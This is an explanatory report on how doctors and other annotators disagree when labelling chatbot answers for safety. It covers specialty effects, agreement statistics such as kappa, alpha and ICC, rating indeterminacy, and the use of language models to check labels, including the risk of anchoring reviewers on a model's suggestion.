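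The multilevel results follow the same pattern. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, a model with only person and conversation terms accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. This small increase doesn't mean that groups judge alike, because the person terms had already accounted for most of what members of the same group had in common.

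Other work suggests that how much annotators' traits help prediction depends on the task and the model. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model with separate components that can specialise in the views of different demographic groups. It predicted toxicity ratings better than several alternatives in every group they examined, and it did well on offensiveness and on ratings of how doctors communicate with patients. On the DICES data, where traits predicted little, the fine-tuned Llama model did better. Depending on the test, 40% to 92% of the annotators had also appeared in the training data. The model may therefore have done well partly because it had learned about individual annotators, so its success doesn't overturn the result for annotators who weren't in the training data.

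Some differences between individuals come from experience and attitudes that a form asking for age and gender doesn't cover. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which people's social media use and their views on whether toxic content was a problem greatly helped predict their labels. Race also helped, but gender and education did not. For doctors, the equivalent might be how often they prescribe the drug in question or whether they have seen it harm someone. A few such questions could be more useful to the company than a longer list of demographic ones.

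Annotators' backgrounds predict their individual labels only weakly, so the company has good reason not to treat one community doctor as representative of the rest, though it shouldn't ignore the panel's make-up. The four community doctors on the panel may happen to be lenient, and the company would need more of them to find out whether community doctors in general are.

### Specialty in medical panels

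Professional background could matter more than demographics because it determines which treatments people know and provide. To help write clinical guidelines, researchers ask panels of doctors to rate how appropriate a treatment is in each of many situations, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Several studies from long before chatbots compared these ratings across specialties.

Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, looked back at a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 situations, the three vascular surgeons gave an average appropriateness rating of 5.1, while the six other physicians gave 4.5. For 221 situations in which the panel also rated whether surgery was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. The surgeons' ratings were also closer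 to the recommendations of their own professional societies. These figures imply an average appropriateness rating of 4.7 for the whole panel, whereas a panel of surgeons alone would have given 5.1 for the same patients and evidence. But there were only three surgeons, and however many situations they rated, they may have been keener on operating than most of their colleagues.

Relias Media's *Physicians give mixed angiography ratings* summarises a larger survey, in which physicians rated how appropriate coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, was after a heart attack. Cardiologists rated it more appropriate than primary care doctors did when patients had complications. For patients without complications, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures gave higher ratings than other cardiologists, and physicians at hospitals that offered the treatments angiography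 often leads to gave higher ratings than physicians elsewhere. Still, the physicians' ratings were within one point of an expert panel's in 17 of the 20 situations. That is reassuring about the panel, though one point is more than the 0.6-point gap between surgeons' and other physicians' ratings of the appropriateness of aneurysm surgery.

The best evidence on the size of specialty effects comes from Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*. They criticise many earlier panel studies for treating one doctor's many ratings as independent, the same problem as in POPQUORN. Their own study had 263 general practitioners (GPs) and 83 mental health professionals in England rate four treatments across 64 scenarios. The patients had chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain. A multilevel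 model of the first ratings, which people gave before any discussion, leads to these differences for chronic fatigue syndrome:

| Treatment | GPs' rating compared with mental health professionals' (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | −1.2 |
| Behavioural therapy | −0.6 |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | +0.3 |
| Antidepressants | +0.3 |

The difference between the professions on cognitive behavioural therapy was about one and a half times the standard deviation of individual participants' overall leanings, so the researchers could infer a good deal about a person's view of that treatment from their profession. But averaged over all four treatments, the professions differed by only about 0.3 points, because differences in opposite directions partly cancelled. For the same reason, the company should compare its doctors separately for each main type of advice.

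Age and sex had smaller effects, which Carpenter and colleagues think would rarely matter in practice. Older participants were less favourable towards treating chronic fatigue syndrome than towards treating the other two conditions. In recordings of the discussions, some participants doubted that the syndrome existed. Such doubts may have been more common among older professionals, so a belief about this one illness, rather than age in general, may have lowered their ratings. Such beliefs can also differ within a specialty, as when psychiatrists have different clinical philosophies.

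Discussion didn't remove the difference between the professions. Participants saw their group's ratings, and most groups also met to discuss them. Participants then moved their own ratings about 0.3 points towards the group's middle rating for every point they had been away from it. But mental health professionals raised their ratings of cognitive behavioural therapy slightly more than GPs did. After adjudication, a panel can have a single label for each item even though its specialties still hold different views.

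The researchers drew their participants at random from national lists, which is much better than asking colleagues, but only about 6% of the GPs they invited to meetings took part. Those who accepted may have had stronger opinions about these treatments than those who declined.

In the earlier research that Carpenter and colleagues describe, people who provide a treatment tend to rate it more favourably than people who don't, while ratings don't differ consistently by nationality. Providers could favour their own procedure because they earn money from it, because they are skilled at it, or because they have seen patients do well after it. The ratings don't show which explanation is right or which specialty has better judgement, but they do show that a panel's answer can depend on which specialties are included.

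### Too few experts in each group

These medical studies are about treatments, and their results may not apply to a chatbot's answers. Specialty could affect safety labels in either direction. A surgeon who favours an operation might be more lenient towards an answer recommending it, or might notice more mistakes in how the answer describes it.

DICES allows a comparison of experts' and the public's safety labels for AI conversations. An in-house safety expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the public majority's on 34% of the conversations. The expert label was unsafe and the public majority's was safe on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. The experts belong to the team that writes the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a rule more strictly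 while the public relied on its own opinion. The comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of knowing the rules. Both effects are a concern for a company whose safety staff check its doctors' labels.

Testing whether doctors' specialty, country or seniority changes their labels takes many more doctors than most medical AI datasets include. Panels of two to six, like those of Jamil and Schmitt, *SAFE-Teen* and *CQA-Eval*, are far too small, and even *MedConceal* recorded details for only about five participants per country. Large general-population datasets are unusual too. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) note that most datasets with individual labels and annotators' personal traits have far fewer annotators than the one they used.

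With so few people, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the groups agree. Suppose the company's 16 hospital doctors and 4 community doctors called the same share of answers unsafe. With the standard error of 4.5 points calculated earlier, that result would still be compatible with a true difference of nearly 9 points in either direction. Recruiting another 12 community doctors, to make 16 in each group, would reduce the range to about 5.5 points either way. Comparing junior and senior doctors within each workplace as well would leave only about eight people in each of the four groups, and the uncertainty would increase again.

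## Measuring how far trained reviewers agree with one another

Doctors who share a background still disagree, and the company needs to know how often before it scores a model against them. Suppose a model agrees with one doctor on 85% of answers. That is about as close as a colleague would come if two doctors typically agree on 84%, but well short if they typically agree on 97%.

The model's score also depends on how the researchers combine the experts' labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of health studies that used model judges, cites one judge whose labels matched at least one expert's 83% of the time but the majority's only 51%. When experts are split, almost any label matches somebody's, so matching at least one expert can be very easy.

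### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label is common. If two doctors each picked 10 of 100 answers at random and called them unsafe, they would still agree on about 82 answers, because both would call most of them safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

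Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The top of the fraction is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. In both of these invented cases, two doctors agree on 90 of 100 answers:

| | Few answers called unsafe | Half of answers called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
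| Both doctors say unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first case, if the doctors labeled independently, the chance that both would say unsafe is 0.1 × 0.1 and the chance that both would say safe is 0.9 × 0.9, for a total of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. When one doctor calls an answer unsafe, the other agrees only half the time in the first case, compared with nine times out of ten in the second. A company that mainly wants to find unsafe answers should worry about the first result, even though the percent agreement is the same in both cases.

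A low kappa can occur because unsafe answers are rare, even when the raters are careful. Suppose two doctors each mislabel a random 5% of answers. They will agree on about 90% of answers regardless of how many are unsafe, but their kappa will be about 0.81 if half the answers are truly unsafe and 0.47 if only one in 18 is. A kappa from everyday chatbot answers is therefore hard to compare with one from a test full of difficult cases. Readers can interpret a kappa better if the company also publishes the share of answers that each doctor called unsafe.

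Kappa is also less precise when one label is rare. With 100 answers, its standard error is about 0.17 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The 0.44 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8, and the company would need many more answers to narrow that range.

### Larger panels and graded scores

Kappa in this form compares two raters who choose between categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with larger panels, with missing labels, and with graded scores, where a 1 against a 5 should count as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5:

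α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To calculate alpha, researchers estimate chance disagreement by pooling all the raters' labels and working out how much two labels drawn at random would differ. Kappa and alpha usually give similar values, but they can differ when raters have very different habits. Suppose one doctor scores every answer 4 and another scores every answer 2. If we treat the scores as categories, kappa is 0 because the doctors never agree and, given their habits, would never be expected to agree by chance. Alpha is close to −1 because the doctors always disagree, while two scores drawn from the pool would differ only about half the time. Alpha can therefore be negative just because raters use different parts of the scale.

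For graded scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. A common version is:

ICC = variation between items / (variation between items + consistent differences between raters + remaining variation)

A widely used guide calls values below 0.40 poor and values of 0.75 or more excellent. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) considers the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) a better measure of agreement on grades than Pearson's correlation, which ignores consistent differences in strictness. For example, if one doctor always scores a point below another, their Pearson correlation is perfect even though they never give the same grade.

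*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that five common correlation measures all give the same number for yes-or-no labels, so a paper that reports several of them appears to have more evidence than it does. The same work surveyed 24 papers on model judges and found that they rarely stated how they had handled ties, invalid outputs or refusals to choose.

### How much of the gap is chance

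How ties are handled can change the result a great deal. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine companies, the newest released in March 2026. On MT-Bench, a test in which people and models choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie, raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa for every model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and a raw agreement of 85%. On two other tests, the gap averaged about 24 and 10 points.

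Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it on MT-Bench. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of about 0.78, yet they report about 0.48 for such models. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all comparisons, so the models seem to have had trouble with ties.

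They also say that chance agreement is higher when all labels are equally common. The invented example with the two doctors shows the opposite. Chance agreement was 50% when they used both labels equally and 82% when most labels were "safe". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and suggests that one category dominated. But if the study used two labels, equal use of both would produce almost exactly the same kappa.

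Despite these problems, the comparison is a good reason not to rely on a single percentage or test. By kappa, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether models can pick out objectively correct answers.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Trained reviewers can agree very little when they rate something as open-ended as a chatbot's response to a distressed person. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it.

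The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes in a joint session, where they went through the rating scales, scored practice responses and discussed their differences. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them, on eight factors with scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Agreement was poor on every factor:

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
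|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
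| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICCs understate how closely the psychiatrists agreed on harm. Most responses received high scores for both harm factors, meaning little or no harm, so there were few real differences between responses. This lowers the ICC, just as kappa falls when unsafe answers are rare. On severity of harm, a psychiatrist's score was typically only about half a point from the average of the three.

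The negative alpha for boundaries is a clearer sign of trouble. This factor covers whether a response makes clear what an AI system cannot do and recommends professional help when needed. Jafari and colleagues describe the psychiatrists' disagreement as worse than chance. The negative alpha mainly reflects the psychiatrists' use of different parts of the scale. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the responses, while rater A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. The ICC is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists ranked the responses a little alike rather than in opposite orders.

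The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning hallucinations, though only marginally, whereas according to the paper they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their ratings deviated from their mean by an average of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest figure. These differences are modest, but seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

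After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A looked first at whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed a harmless one even if it offered little else. Rater B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and look for help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Rater C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. On boundaries, rater A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

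Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy. The interviews fit the boundary scores well but the harm scores less well. Rater C gave the highest harm scores, and a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm, so rater C apparently saw the least potential for harm. Jafari and colleagues took the high scores to mean that rater C saw the most. Rater C may have been strict about empathy and boundaries but lenient about harm, or may have read the harm scales backwards. Either way, the scores don't support the paper's description of one expert who judged the responses both more harmful and less helpful than the others did.

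### Slips, unclear guidelines and different standards

Reviewers can disagree because one of them makes a mistake, because the guidelines are unclear, or because they hold different professional standards. Each cause needs a different remedy, but an agreement score doesn't show which one led to the disagreement.

A slip is a label that the reviewer would change on a second look, such as one caused by a wrong click or a missed sentence. Researchers can estimate how common slips are by having people label some items twice, weeks apart, without seeing their earlier labels. If the company's doctors agree with their own earlier labels no more often than they agree with each other, slips and hesitation could explain all of their disagreement. If they agree with themselves much more often, they also differ from each other in some more lasting way. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that studies of model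 judges often leave out this check for both models and people. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each response only once, so they can't tell how many of the differences between psychiatrists were slips.

Averaging or voting corrects many slips. Adjudication can correct them too, because a doctor who missed a dangerous dose will usually change the label once a colleague points it out. But a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts (an alpha of 0.99 between runs). Yet when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

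Unclear guidelines leave reviewers to guess what a label means. The boundaries scale in the psychiatrists' study probably had this problem. Its level 2 covers responses that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment, so a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale. Rater C may have given such a response a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and rater A a 4 for appropriate behavior. Discussion during training can reveal such a gap, but the project then has to rewrite the guidelines and relabel earlier items so that all the labels follow the same rule.

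Clearer rules may explain why another group reached much higher agreement on a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed mental health clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Three of the clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, with an alpha of 0.77. All three gave the same rating in about 75% of the 450 cases, and all three differed in only one.

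These clinicians had trained and practised together, and they filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of giving an overall score. The guidelines also settled the question that had divided the psychiatrists, since they classed a chatbot's failure to say it was an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the safety test the clinicians used, credits narrower questions, asked in a fixed order, with helping model judges agree with clinicians. Such questions may also have helped the clinicians agree with one another.

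The two studies also differ in other ways, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the guidelines. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that built the test, and may already have shared its views. They also received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues show that clinicians can learn to apply a detailed rule consistently, but outside clinicians might object to it.

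Different professional standards are the hardest cause of disagreement to deal with. If the labels are prescriptive, training can teach people to apply a rule they wouldn't have chosen, which is often what a project needs. If Jafari and colleagues had added a sentence saying whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI, the psychiatrists might have agreed far more about boundaries, but only because the researchers would already have chosen between rater A's standard and rater C's.

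If the labels are meant to record professional opinion, training people to agree destroys that information. Adjudication has the same drawback and may leave the differences in place, as discussion did in the English panel study by Carpenter and colleagues. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, since one of them would have had to give up a defensible view. But they didn't try it, and the psychiatrists might have settled some differences easily.

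### Whether averaging erases real positions

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the result is a compromise that no expert holds. Their best example is the boundaries factor, where the mean of the three psychiatrists' average scores is about 3.2. Level 3 on that scale describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, which matches neither rater A's nor rater C's view of a typical response. A chatbot trained to score well on such averages might add half-hearted disclaimers that satisfy nobody.

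As with the company's hospital doctors, a larger panel would only make the average steadier. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, expanding the panel from these three psychiatrists to 32 like them would raise the reliability of the average boundaries score from 0.22 to about 0.75, which counts as excellent under the usual guide. If the profession is split over disclaimers, the average will still fall between the two camps.

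But with one psychiatrist for each philosophy, the study can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person. Rater C may represent a school of thought or may just have unusual views about disclaimers. One of the three psychiatrists demanded an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. By the standard calculation, that result is compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 91% of the profession doing the same. The interviews don't resolve this uncertainty, because the psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, and people can find good reasons for choices they made on a general impression. The scores show signs of such impressions. Severity and likelihood of harm were supposed to be separate factors, but their ratings were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers call the study an existence proof and want others to repeat it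 with more panels.

How much an average hides also depends on the kind of label. If each doctor labels an answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the average is the share who consider it unsafe, which is what the company wants to know about the profession. A majority vote discards that share, and an average score of 3 doesn't show whether the doctors gave three 3s or a 1, a 3 and a 5. The company can avoid most of this loss by keeping every doctor's label. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start, and sending the items they disagree on most for further human review.

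### When more than one label is defensible

A single reviewer may also think that two labels are equally reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most projects make reviewers choose one label anyway, and the choice then depends on habit. One doctor may call every borderline answer unsafe to be careful, while another uses the word only for clear dangers. If both would have accepted either label, they disagree because the form made them choose one. If one would accept only "safe" and the other only "unsafe", they have different standards. Reviewers' response sets, Guerdan and colleagues' term for all the labels each reviewer considers reasonable, distinguish the two cases.

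Forcing a choice can also make a company pick the wrong model. In an invented example, the company wants to withhold any answer that a doctor could reasonably call unsafe. Of 100 answers, 10 are clearly unsafe and 20 could go either way, so it should withhold 30. When the doctors have to choose, they call the 20 borderline answers safe:

| Answers | Doctors' choice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
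| 70 clearly safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 20 borderline | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 10 clearly unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5 unsafe, 5 safe |
| Agreement with doctors | | 80% | 95% |
| Number correctly withheld, out of 30 | | 30 | 5 |

Model B agrees with the doctors more often because it resolves borderline cases as they do, but it misses half of the clearly dangerous answers. If the company had collected response sets, it would have seen that model A's 20 apparent mistakes were labels the doctors also found reasonable. The company can't work this out from the forced choices alone. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced choices when a task doesn't tell reviewers how to handle borderline cases.

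*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested the problem on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual agreement measures performed up to 31% worse at the final task, such as filtering out bad responses, than judges chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one measure of agreement when judging whether summaries were fluent. But its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the estimate from the best judge for that purpose.

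These figures depend partly on assumptions. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated the response sets, using different rates at which a person who chose the negative label might also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of rates from the models, which varied widely. On the fluency task, for example, the rate was 10% for one model and 53% for another. Doctors might fall outside that range, and the models are now old. More capable models may recognise borderline cases better, but they still have to choose one label when the form allows only one.

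The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "could be either" and tell reviewers exactly when to use it. A team that already has forced choices can ask reviewers to label a small sample both ways and use the results to adjust the rest. In the simulations, about 100 such items worked almost as well as response sets for the whole dataset. Considering every possible label takes reviewers more effort, so the company will probably have to pay its doctors for somewhat more time per answer.

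## Setting up a check of labels by a model

Once the company knows how often its doctors disagree, it may want to use a language model to check their labels for mistakes. It has to decide whether to show the model the existing label, what to do with labels the model flags, and what to show the doctors when they look again. These choices affect which mistakes the check can find.

### Four designs

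| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model labels each item afresh, and the company compares the results | Items on which the model and the annotator differ | Which of them is right, and errors they share |
| The model sees each label and accepts or rejects it | Labels the model finds hard to defend | Plausible but wrong labels, and labels that should be there but aren't |
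| The model flags labels for people to recheck | Which of the flagged labels are wrong | Errors among the labels the model accepted |
| People check the model's labels | Labels that people find clearly wrong | What people would have chosen without seeing the label |

In the first design, a blind check, the model doesn't see the existing label and so can't be swayed by it. The accept-or-reject design suits items with several defensible labels, because the model can accept a label it would not have chosen. For the same reason, it also accepts more labels that are doubtful.

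Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, used the accept-or-reject design to build a dataset of names in Luxembourgish sentences. Software had labelled people, places and other names in about 75,000 sentences, mostly by following links in Wikipedia. Models then decided whether to keep or discard each sentence, which cost about $25 with the cheapest of the best-performing models. On a sample of 500 sentences, two native speakers agreed on 414 (a kappa of 0.66), and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched their consensus on 405 (a kappa of 0.62).

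The models did much worse on some kinds of sentence. GPT-5 discarded every sentence with a "miscellaneous" name that the annotators would have kept, and Google's Gemma 3 27B discarded all 60 sentences that correctly had no labels. Newer models may do better, but any such filter can remove a whole category from a dataset. If the company's verifier wrongly rejected most "unsafe" labels on answers about sleeping pills, and the company dropped those answers, its chatbot would look safer on that topic than it is.

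Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, used newer models to check links between phrases in British car adverts and the manufacturer's list of features for each car. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had made the links, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each judged 1,445 of them. Claude rejected 1.5% and GPT rejected 2.3%. The researchers told both models to reject a link only when confident it was wrong, so the true error rate may be higher. The check also could not find links that Gemini had missed, which may be the larger problem. On a sample that people had also labelled, Gemini made only 63% of the links that the people had made, although some of the people's links were mistakes.

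### The arithmetic of flagging

Suppose the company has 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, and a verifier that catches 80% of wrong labels and accepts 90% of right ones. The second column of figures shows the same verifier at work on labels of which only 2% are wrong:

| | 10% of labels wrong | 2% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Right labels flagged | 90 | 98 |
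| Total flagged | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | 47% | 14% |
| Total accepted | 830 | 886 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 20 | 4 |

In the first case, the verifier agrees with 83% of the original labels, including 20 that are wrong. A perfect verifier would agree with only the 90% that are correct. A verifier that accepted every label would agree with 100% and find no errors, so high agreement with the existing labels is a poor measure of a verifier.

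When only 2% of labels are wrong, agreement rises to about 89%, but doctors would have to recheck about seven flagged labels for every error they found, compared with about two in the first case. After many false alarms, they may also start to dismiss flags without much thought.

If the doctors recheck every flagged label and make no mistakes, the number of errors falls from 100 to 20 in the first case and from 20 to 4 in the second. Automatically reversing each flagged label, from safe to unsafe or the other way round, would save the doctors' time, but it reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In the first case, it would correct 80 labels and make 90 correct ones wrong, leaving 110 errors. In the second, it would raise the number of errors from 20 to 102.

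In practice, the company doesn't know that its verifier catches 80% of wrong labels, and it can't work this out from the flagged labels alone. To estimate the rate, it also has to recheck a random sample of the labels the verifier accepted. A sample of 200 would contain about five errors in the first case and about one in the second, so a precise estimate takes a much larger sample when errors are rare. The company can later use the same sample to correct its results for the verifier's mistakes.

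### Sending disputed labels to experts

Real flags can be about as reliable as those in the first case. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in four public datasets whose labels record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They relabelled 160 items from each dataset by combining the answers of four models, including GPT-4, to several versions of the same question. Two experts from the research team then labelled the items on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label. The experts saw neither label and worked independently before discussing their disagreements.

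| Dataset | Models disagreed with original label | Original label wrong | Share of disputes in which the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These percentages correspond to 84 errors in 182 disputes, or 46%. As expected, flags were most reliable in the dataset with the most errors and least reliable in the one with the fewest. They were also more reliable when the models were more confident. When the models gave a different label a probability above 95%, the original was wrong more than two thirds of the time. That is above the half needed for automatic reversal, and classifiers improved by up to 4% when Nahum and colleagues reversed or removed confidently disputed labels in the training data.

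Nobody rechecked the other 458 items, on which the models agreed with the original label. The researchers treated those labels as correct, so their error rates leave out any mistakes the models shared. By the table's figures, the combined models matched 72% of the original labels and 85% of the corrected ones. Their score could only rise, because every correction replaced an original label with the models' answer. Checking the 458 items could only have lowered the 85%, since any error there would also be the models' error, so 85% is best read as an upper limit. Much of the improvement is probably real, though, because the experts didn't know which label was the original and which was the models'.

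Experts can't always settle a dispute over a label. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) studied a public dataset of questions to therapists, labelled for biased patterns of thinking such as assuming without evidence that other people look down on you. The original annotators had agreed on only 34% of the messages that two of them labelled. The researchers had GPT-4 label each message five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. GPT-4 was fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 between runs.

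Three psychology experts then examined 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed. They saw both labels in random order, without knowing which was which, and could choose either, both, neither or part of one. Each expert chose the two sources almost equally often. One rejected both labels in 45% of cases, and the others in 5% and 9%. Agreement among the three was low (a kappa of 0.20).

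The even split could mean that the two sets of labels are equally good, or that the experts were often close to guessing. Many of the messages describe events rather than thoughts, and a therapist would normally ask more questions before naming a distortion. Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than those trained on the original ones. But they tested each classifier against labels from its own source, so the higher scores show only that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict.

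### The pull of a label already on the screen

People who see a plausible answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it matters whenever the company's doctors review a label with the model's suggestion in front of them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of showing annotators a model's labels in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotes from discussions in New York about health and Covid vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels, either as text beside the quote or already highlighted in the form.

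A majority of workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they did. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. A project that reported this increase as better agreement between annotators would partly be measuring how often they had followed the same suggestion.

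The suggestions also raised GPT-4's score, although its own labels were the same. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions could also change conclusions about the discussions. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared in 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but didn't finish faster, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

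Some of the added labels may have been improvements, since people can easily overlook one of 20 themes and a suggestion can remind them of it. The experiment had no independent set of right answers, so its results can't separate useful reminders from undue influence. It also didn't test experts, who may be more willing to overrule a model in their own field.

A smaller comparison found that showing annotators the model's labels had less effect. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, asked two annotators to check labels that DeepSeek-V3 had given to 40 Polish texts. There were 24 labels for tone and emotion, such as "angry" and "funny". When the annotators could see the model's labels, they agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they kept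 the labels in view for another 160 texts.

Two annotators and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Seeing the model's labels also had less room to change these annotators' answers, because they mostly agreed with the model even when they couldn't see its labels, unlike the crowd workers in New York's case. Anchoring probably does the most harm when people would otherwise disagree with the model, and a check is supposed to find those cases.

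Suggestions from a model can save annotators time. In Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, 18 volunteers divided 30 videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal, for example because it showed a crime or an accident. Six people labelled each video, three of them with segments suggested by a model. The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. They also raised agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

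Gutiérrez and colleagues tested whether the suggestions had distorted people's judgement by comparing each person's labels with the consensus of all six. People with and without suggestions were about equally close to the consensus (0.64 and 0.63), so the researchers concluded that there was no distortion. But half of the six had seen the suggestions, and if the model had influenced them, the consensus would have moved towards the model too. A fairer test would compare both groups with a consensus of other people who had worked without suggestions.

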